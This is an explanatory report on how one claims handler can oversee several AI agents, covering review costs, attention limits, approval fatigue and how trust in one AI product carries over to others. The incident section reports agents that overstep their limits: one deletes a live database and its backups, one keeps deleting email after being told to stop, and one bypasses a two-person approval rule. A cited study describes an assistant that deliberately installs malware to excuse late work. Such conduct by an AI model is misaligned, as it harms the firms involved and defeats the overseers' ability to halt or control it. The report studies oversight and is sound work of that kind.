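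The guidance applies only indirectly to products like the office's. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It gives no formula for classifying models, so two banks could reasonably classify the same model differently.

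### Where the rule breaks down

The loss from an error is often the hardest number to supply. Baudin thinks most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to estimate. For a similar problem, Lijo calculates the loss at which the decision changes and lets people judge whether the real loss is higher. For a letter, that loss is $4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or $100. The office assumed an average loss of $50, but that average combines letters with a clumsy sentence and letters that promise cover the policy does not give, and the latter could cost thousands. The handler should probably read every letter that mentions cover or a sum of money and leave the rest unread.

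Errors can also come in clusters. At 0.5% of about 5,000 payments a year, the office can expect 25 wrong payments. If they are spread over the year, it loses $20,000 about every two weeks. If they all happen on one night because a bank has changed its file format, it loses $500,000 at once, which a small firm might not survive. The rule's result is the same in both cases. Clusters also weaken the evidence from samples. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent trials, so 48 clean items from the same garage are weak evidence about the rest of the post. The bank guidance similarly warns that models that depend on the same data or methods may fail together. If the research assistant and the chatbot run on the same underlying model, the letter may repeat the memo's mistake.

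The most serious problem is that *L* may leave out harm to people outside the firm. If a wrong memo leads the office to refuse a valid claim for $8,000, the claimant loses $8,000. The office loses something only if she complains or sues, and otherwise it saves money. An office that counts only its own losses would therefore review too little where its customers need protection. With *L* at $8,000, reading a memo is worth the cost if the error rate is above about 0.23%. The handler could then no longer skip the burst-pipe memos, because she would need almost 1,300 memos without an error to show a rate that low, and her trial had only 100.

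Even with the claimant's loss included, the rule would let the office accept some wrongful refusals because preventing them takes too much staff time. Lonkar's framework limits such trade-offs by setting a maximum rate for each critical kind of error before testing begins. A product qualifies for automatic processing only if the upper bound on its error rate is below that maximum, and good results on other measures cannot make up for failing this test. The office could set a maximum for wrongful refusals and have someone read every memo until the research assistant meets it, even if the reviews cost more than they save.

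## Supervising many agents at the same time

The handler can read a finished memo whenever it suits her, but several agents that work for long stretches may need her at once. Suppose the office adds six such agents, four to gather documents for routine claims and two less capable ones to follow up with garages about repair estimates. Whether she can supervise all six depends on how long each can work without her and how much of her time it then needs.

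### Fan-out and the attention sum

Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University studied this problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time, *N*, which is how long it can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. If it then needs a person for a time *I*, it takes up this share of her attention:

*I* ÷ (*I* + *N*)

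The inverse, (*I* + *N*) ÷ *I*, is the "fan-out", an estimate of how many such robots one person can run. An agent that works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention takes a tenth of a person's time, so its fan-out is ten.

*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) adds up the share of the operator's time that each robot in a mixed team needs. If the total is above 1, an operator who can deal with only one robot at a time cannot keep up.

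| Agents | Works alone (*N*) | Then needs (*I*) | Share each | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four document agents | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Two garage agents | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| A third garage agent | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.25 | 1.15 |

The handler could in theory supervise the first six agents, but not the seventh as well. A garage agent takes as much of her time as two and a half document agents, so the number of agents is a poor measure of her workload. If her own claims fill half her day, her limit is 0.5, and the four document agents nearly use it up.

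A longer neglect time does not always help. An agent that runs for 54 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention still takes a tenth of its supervisor's time. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful.

### Why the real limit is lower

A total below 1 means that the handler has enough time overall, but she may not have it when an agent needs her. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) therefore uses a stricter test, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. The six agents fail this test because one garage agent works alone for only 12 minutes, while the other five need 16 minutes of her time.

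She could still just manage if she kept to a perfect timetable, visiting each garage agent every 15 minutes and each document agent every 30. That would leave her only two free minutes in every half hour, so one difficult question would make the next agents wait.

Real requests arrive at irregular times. With ten document agents, the number that fan-out allows, the 27 and 3 minutes may be averages around which the actual times vary randomly. If both times follow exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 6 minutes for 3 minutes of attention. The handler would be busy only 83% of the time, because requests sometimes bunch together and sometimes there are none.

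Switching between agents takes time too. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If the handler needs one extra minute per visit to remember which claim an agent was working on, the total for her six agents rises from 0.9 to about 1.1. Olsen and Wood also found that neglect times measured in advance were too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or did not trust it with a long task. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the basic formula also leaves out false alarms.

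The order in which she answers matters because each answer delays the other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search the records for a missing fact, ask a shared supervisor or carry on with other work. It proves that no policy that considers each agent separately is optimal in general. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, since it can continue while it waits. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the supervisor's answers are always right, which is optimistic when she has a queue of questions.

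Software developers probably have the most experience of supervising several agents at once, and they seem to run far fewer than ten. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the researchers' own organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Developers still missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen, a log and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention, and 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

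An office can estimate how many agents one handler can supervise by adding agents one at a time until the amount of finished work stops rising. Olsen and Goodrich describe this test for robots. The office should count only correct work, because a handler who approves everything without reading it can keep many agents busy.

### How oversight changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people who had signed up since September 2025 used it. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn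 lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This shift from approving to monitoring lets an agent work longer without the user's input.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions several. The default setting pushes new users towards approval. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start. It is also unclear whether the pattern would hold in an insurance office, because code is unusually easy to test before release, whereas checking a coverage memo takes much the same expertise as writing one.

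The data cannot show whether experienced users catch more errors, because users also interrupt for other reasons. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not count the errors in the roughly 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt. A rising interruption rate could mean that users are supervising better or that Claude is making more mistakes.

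On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions may catch a misunderstanding before it does damage, though Anthropic warns that they may be unnecessary or badly timed. Each question also gives someone supervising six agents one more thing to answer.

Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This conflicts with the Spanish regulator's advice on high-risk uses. Anthropic's data cannot settle the disagreement, because the company sells the agent and the data do not measure harm or errors caught. However, the data suggest that the rule would not suit how many experienced users work, and that they might approve actions without reading them.

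### Judging an agent's work afterwards

A person who lets agents run must often judge the result from a record of the agents' actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

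In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

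The third study tested a new display that included the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. They caught errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

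The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement, and the researchers wrote the annotations by hand. Still, an office that bought such a display might see review times fall and decide to give the handler more agents. *I* in the attention sum would be smaller, but *d* in the review rule, the chance of catching an error, would be no higher.

### Whether the work wears down the overseer

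*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of agents weakens the abilities oversight requires. Someone who approves one prompt after another stops paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. She is then least prepared when the agent has to hand back a rare problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

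A more speculative risk arises if developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. Oversight would then get worse even if the overseers did not change.

This position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from activities other than supervision, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Nobody in the work described here has followed the same overseers for months to see whether they catch fewer errors. The question matters in practice because a later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

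One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. In response to another objection, they agree that better displays would help but argue that displays cannot relieve fatigue after a long session. The third study of Magentic-UI gives some support to their caution about displays.

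The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest include breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The overseer could also record her own view before she sees the agent's. An office could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It could also plant errors in the work and, if the overseer misses one, treat that as a sign that she needs a break or a change of task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. An overseer who knew that the office was timing her reviews might also leave the page open longer.

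### Failures that leave no time to intervene

Some agents fail too suddenly for a supervisor to respond. The fan-out model does not account for this, because it assumes that a neglected agent gets worse gradually or stops and waits. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. They sorted the failures into 12 types, and an incident could belong to more than one. All 12 types occurred at both levels.

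The mix of failures differed between high and low autonomy, however. In 60 incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were at high autonomy. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Of the 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people, 114 were at low autonomy. Keeping a person involved at each step evidently does not guarantee that they will notice a mistake.

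These counts cover only failures that journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products rather than greater autonomy. The high-autonomy class is broad, including both cases where a person approves a plan beforehand and cases where a person sees only a summary afterwards.

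Individual cases are more useful to an office than the totals. A Meta employee watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 messages. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The resulting outage lasted about 13 hours.

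Wang and colleagues conclude that people need controls between letting an agent run and switching it off, and that instructions in a prompt do not reliably limit what an agent does. For the payment agent, the office could set the cap in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it, and hold each transfer for an hour so the handler can cancel it. The agent would also need its own login, without the handler's authority to approve payments.

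## When expectations of one product carry over to another

The claims handler keeps a separate page for each product, but her trust in one may still affect her trust in another. If the claims-research assistant invents a policy exclusion, she may start rechecking the document sorter's post, even though the sorter has made no more mistakes than usual. Or, after a year of well-sorted post, she may come to think the office's AI is dependable and read the assistant's memos less closely. Both are examples of carry-over, which means applying expectations learned from one product or task to another where they do not hold. She has replaced her mental model of each product, or working picture of what it does and where it fails, with a single model of "the AI" in general.

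People who distrust a good product because another one is bad waste time checking it. In the office's example week, reading all the sorted post would lose $1,680. Leaving the memos unread that week would lose $5,000, because trust carried over from a good product lets errors through. Researchers have mostly studied the spread of distrust, although the spread of trust is worse in this office.

Carrying expectations over from one product to another is a mistake only if the products have no reason to fail together. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. An operator there may be right to stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. Likewise, if the research assistant and the chatbot share an underlying model, an invented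 exclusion in a memo would be a good reason to check the letters more carefully, but not to doubt a sorter that another provider built on different software.

### One overall impression of several aids

People who use several automated aids may trust each one according to its own record, which psychologists call component-specific trust, or trust or distrust them all as one unit, which they call system-wide trust. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which of these people do. Their 36 participants watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also tracking a moving target. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judge each aid separately.

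When two aids differ in accuracy, a single estimate for both is wrong about each. If one aid is right 70% of the time and the other is always right, their average accuracy is 85%, so a person who relies on the average trusts the first aid too much and the second too little.

*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, because two might be too few to draw general conclusions. The gauges had aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall when they received information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid showed that their trust was still largely system-wide, meaning that they tended to trust the aids as a group rather than individually.

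A third experiment, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), used eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven of the aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. For some participants the faulty aid gave false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. Both kinds of error reduced trust in the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. They made people less willing to act when a good aid raised an alarm (compliance) and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its aid was silent (reliance).

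In the office, a false alarm might be a memo that warns of an exclusion the policy does not contain, and a miss might be a memo that overlooks a real one. On this evidence, a product that keeps raising false alarms could damage the handler's trust in the other products more than one that misses real problems. This may be partly because false alarms are easier to notice.

With one aid at 70% and seven at 100%, the average is about 96%. Someone who trusted all eight at that level would underrate the good aids by 4 points and overrate the bad one by 26. An office whose products are mostly dependable may therefore be at more risk of relying too much on its one bad product than of neglecting the good ones. However, this calculation gives failures and successes equal weight. If people give failures more weight, distrust will spread further than the average implies.

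Not every experiment has found system-wide trust. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed. People's trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two. Lopez and colleagues reviewed later research and found that system-wide trust was much more common, and that it led people to respond more slowly, perform worse and spend more time checking subsystems that worked perfectly.

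Lopez and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. The first is that many of the later experiments gave people little time, a hard main task or a second task to do at the same time, which may have left them no attention to spare for keeping separate records. The second is that Lee and Moray's participants used the plant over several days, whereas most later experiments lasted about an hour. Nobody had tested either explanation directly when Lopez and colleagues wrote. If the first is right, the handler will be most prone to carry-over in busy weeks, when she also has the least time to check.

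Trust can also fall when the work has not suffered. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, showed online participants a swarm of robots, some of which had stopped working properly. The more robots had degraded, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it found. The four document agents the office considered adding would be loosely similar. If one stalled and the other three covered for it, the handler might trust the whole group less, even though the files still arrived complete.

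### Thirteen fighter pilots

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers with little experience of the equipment. A team led by US Air Force researchers instead tested 13 experienced fighter pilots, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, watched the drones for errors, reported anything odd and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios, but its presence did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable drones.

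A study of 13 people can easily miss a real effect, though. Suppose a bad drone lowers trust in the others by half a standard deviation, a medium effect by psychologists' convention. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without the bad drone would detect this only about 38% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the study would have needed about 34 pilots. With 13 pilots, only an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is large, would be detected that often. Each pilot rated many drones, which makes the ratings more precise, but they still come from only 13 people.

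The study is still useful evidence against a very large effect in people like these. The sample was also big enough to show that the unreliable drone significantly increased the pilots' mental workload. The study cannot show why the pilots differed from the students, if they did. The pilots had more experience, but their task was also more realistic, and no novices flew the same scenarios for comparison. The lead author, Joseph Lyons, told Dolan that the findings need replication in other settings.

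People also differ in ways that an average can hide. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang on how individuals judged one AI agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed assimilation, meaning their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Some showed contrast, so a good agent looked better beside a bad one. Others showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

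If the 13 pilots included some of each, their reactions could have partly cancelled out and left an average close to zero. Similarly, in an office with two handlers, a bad mistake by the research assistant may lead one to doubt the sorter and the other to trust it more. A general reminder to "be more careful with AI" would then help at most one of them.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from a wider review that trust in AI varies between individuals. It also describes trust as specific to each agent, which seems to conflict with the gauge experiments, but both can be true. The handler might always trust the sorter more than the research assistant, and still trust both a little less after either one fails.

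### When one AI fails, people doubt others

People often hear about an AI failure from the news or a colleague rather than seeing it firsthand. Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care the state had wrongly cut from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

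The researchers found a similar gap when they asked about unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints. A group of 202 people who worked or had trained in technology gave averages of 5.30 and 4.78, so a technical background did not seem to prevent the gap. In another experiment, 502 people took a 16-question test of their knowledge of AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the failure as much as low scorers.

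Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. Participants rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more alike than people who do it (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in expected errors. The systems might actually have come from different contractors and had little in common.

The gap is modest, about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. The results show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not how far either failure lowered expectations, because everybody in these comparisons had read about a failure. The participants were also members of the public judging a system they had never used, while the handler sees her four products every day.

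Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four more experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* and also found that people generalise more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They offer a different explanation, which is that people seem to regard AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. If Longoni and colleagues are right, an office should respond to a failure by explaining how its other products differ from the one that failed, but if Dai and colleagues are right, it may help more to show that the provider has corrected the fault.

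*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) came closer to the handler's situation because its participants worked with several algorithms on different tasks. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The researchers attributed this to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. This short conference paper is weaker evidence than the larger studies, but it measured willingness to use the algorithms rather than opinions about a stranger's case.

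People also carry moral judgements from one assistant to others of its kind. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software normally. Reading about the chatbot's bad behaviour made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general, and reading about the person's bad behaviour lowered opinions of human assistants by just as much.

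In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged all AIs or all humans instead of only assistants. The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs but no longer lowered opinions of humans. The researchers changed both the name and the size of the group being judged, so the result does not show the effect of the name alone. They also did not measure reliance, and a handler might think an AI product capable of bad conduct but still accept its arithmetic.

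### How beliefs move from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured carry-over in both directions at once. The researchers gave 240 American adults three kinds of task with help from what appeared to be a single AI assistant. They had written its answers beforehand so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. They chose these figures to be far enough apart for people to notice, not to describe current AI products.

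Each participant did ten items of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. For every item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants' opinions of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before they had seen it do that task. The lower figure comes from an analysis that accounts for some people being more optimistic than others throughout. If one person rated the AI 90 at the end of a task and another rated it 30, their ratings at the start of the next would be about 18 to 26 points apart.

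Participants' expectations depended on the impression they had formed of the AI. Once the researchers accounted for a participant's stated belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict what that person would expect next. This belief also strongly predicted whether people would let the AI answer, so a wrong expectation affected what they did. People who were confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often than others who had the same opinion of it.

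Biswas and colleagues treat resetting expectations completely between tasks as the rational standard, which is probably too strict. The participants believed they were using one system, and a system that does one task well may be more likely than average to do another well. Some carry-over would be reasonable until they had evidence about the new task. Carry-over is harder to justify between products from different providers, and the experiment did not test whether people carry over as much when they change products.

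Participants also learned from the new task more slowly than they should have under Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. A convenient way to apply the rule is to treat the belief as a tally of right and wrong answers. Someone who thinks the AI is 90% accurate might hold that belief as firmly as if she had seen 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, or only as firmly as if she had seen 9 right and 1 wrong. The larger the tally, the less each new answer should change her belief.

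To estimate each person's tally, the researchers asked at the start of a task what the person would believe after one correct answer, and after one wrong answer. With a tally of 18 to 2, one more right answer should raise the belief from 90% to 19/21, or 90.5%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 18/21, or 85.7%. For each later answer, the Bayesian change is

(*f* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the Bayesian estimate before that answer, *n* is the size of the starting tally and *t* is the number of answers seen in this task, including the new one. Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with the ones people actually made. On average, people moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far. Fewer than half of the 7,200 updates passed the strictest checks on the starting tallies, but looser checks gave similar results, between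 0.47 and 0.49.

### A worked example

Suppose the handler has seen the chatbot write 18 good letters and 2 bad ones about burst pipes. The office now asks it for letters explaining how a settlement was calculated, and she fully carries over her belief that 90% of its letters will be good. The average participant carried over less, but full carry-over keeps the arithmetic simple. Of the first ten new letters, six are right and four are wrong.

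Under Bayes' rule, she adds the new letters to her tally:

(18 + 6) ÷ (20 + 10) = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%

Her belief should fall by 10 points. At half that rate it falls by 5, so she ends at 85%, while the new letters alone would give an estimate of 60%. Of this 25-point error, 20 points come from starting with the old tally and would remain even if she updated perfectly. Slow updating adds the other 5. If she had begun the new task with almost no opinion, say a tally of one right and one wrong, Bayes' rule would have put her at 7 ÷ 12, or about 58%.

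The last 5 points of expected accuracy can still change what she does. Suppose a letter of this kind takes $7 of her time to review, an undetected error costs $50 on average, and she catches 80% of errors. Review is then worthwhile if more than 17.5% of the letters are wrong. She reads them all if she expects 80% accuracy, since 20% would be wrong, but stops if she expects 85%, since only 15% would be. If the true error rate is 40%, each review would have prevented an average of $16 in losses, so each unread letter costs the office a net $9.

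The same thing happens in reverse when she carries a bad record over to a good product. If her tally is 2 right and 18 wrong, ten correct answers in a row should raise her belief from 10% to 40%, but half-rate updating would leave it at 25%. She would still reject or redo nearly everything from a product that had not yet made a mistake.

This slow learning seems at odds with earlier research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors. The setting may partly explain the difference, because participants in this experiment saw the correct answer every time, which made successes as visible as failures. The handler gets no such feedback on most of her work and is more likely to hear about a letter that went wrong than one that went right. Ten items per task is too few to show whether people eventually correct their expectations.

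### What one answer suggests about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people infer, from how a model answered one question, whether it will get another right. They called this the "human generalization function". They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature.

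When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their minds. This is consistent with the findings of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants formed an impression over ten items before moving on. People may infer little about a system's skill at poetry from a single answer about tax law, but conclude that the system is good in general after a run of good answers on any subject.

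Vafa and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when people use these inferences to decide where to use a model. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. The second model is better, since it can do everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may reasonably trust it with all three subjects. If she asks about each equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time, whereas the first model, which she uses only for arithmetic, will always be right.

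This pattern also appeared in real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models tested, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction made people overconfident. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones probably fail in different places, but an overseer can still be worse off with a more capable product if its failures are harder to guess from its successes.

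*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mistake in ordinary use. People see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions, then wrongly assume it will get simple arithmetic right. The handler could make this mistake with the chatbot, whose letters read well but sometimes contain wrong sums.

### Which remedies work

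Giving people more information has only partly solved this problem. In the four-gauge experiment, feedback improved performance but didn't make trust much more specific. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by James Walliser and colleagues that gave people feedback on every component. The feedback stopped them from trusting all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones.

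Making the products look or sound different has had mixed results. In a 2018 experiment, also described by Lopez and colleagues, people worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Their trust carried over between drones as much as it did for people whose drones looked alike. In some scenarios, the fighter pilots' drones had different names and supposedly different capabilities, which made no significant difference either, but the pilots had shown no measurable carry-over that the names could have reduced. An office may still want names that state a product's limits, but it should not expect them to keep the handler's trust in each product separate.

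Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had an assistant with a different name and voice for each room. The lights in all four rooms worked perfectly for 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living room lights worked only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

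| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, which Lopez and colleagues count as a success. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. This is a contrast effect, in which the other rooms seem better next to the living room, whereas distrust usually spreads. The three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the students with one voice arguably formed the more accurate opinion of them. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this reading but prefer their own, because they think trust in a room should not change when only another room's performance has changed.

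The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often students used the automation in each room. Across both groups, they used it less in the living room and more elsewhere. Separate voices therefore changed how much trust people reported, but the experiment did not detect a change in their behaviour. An overseer's behaviour matters more than their reported trust, and the lights were an easy task with nothing at stake.

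A plain statement that the systems differ had a clearer effect. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different states used different contractors, and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. After reading about one algorithm's failure, these participants rated the likelihood of another algorithm making errors at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those not told this. The 4.64 rating was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person. The office could similarly write the provider and underlying model at the top of each product's page. The handler could then also see when two products share a model, which gives her good reason to generalise.

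The effect of that statement may not last, since participants read it once and gave one rating immediately afterward. The result also covers only the spread of distrust, and no experiment described here tested whether telling people that products differ stops a good product from raising their trust in a bad one.

Longoni and colleagues also found that people stopped generalising from an algorithm's failure when they read that a person would make the final decision in the second system. They rated the likelihood of errors at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone. Human oversight reassured them even though they didn't know whether the overseer caught any errors. The same assumption could mislead an office, because reviewers often miss most of the errors in front of them. The handler should not treat her own presence as evidence that a product is safe.

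The evidence that experience helps is suggestive at best. The fighter pilots and the people who ran the pasteurisation plant for several days kept their trust fairly specific, but neither study compared them with novices doing the same work. Experience can also mislead people, as it did the drivers who became more confident in a car's abilities after half an hour without trouble. General knowledge of AI does not seem to help much. It made no difference in Longoni and colleagues' test, and in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI started out slightly more optimistic about it. Formal training on a product's particular failures might help more, though Stringham and colleagues note that earlier attempts have not fully succeeded.

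Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how reliable the AI is on the current task, for example that it got 8 of the last 10 factual answers right. They did not test this, but it addresses the right problem because it gives people a fresh starting point for each task. The office already has these figures on the handler's pages. They would be more useful on the screen where she reviews the work, shown with the number of cases so that she doesn't give 8 out of 10 as much weight as 80 out of 100.

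An office that has an AI model check its other products may still see carry-over, because AI models can show something similar. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that after one component failed, some of Anthropic's Claude models also began rechecking components that had never failed. The samples were very small, ten with a failure and five without, so the differences between models are uncertain.

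The most dependable protection is probably to decide how much to review without relying on the handler's general impression. The office already does this by starting every new product with full review, and it should do the same when it gives an old product a new task. The handler may still read with too much or too little suspicion, but she will at least be reading the right material.

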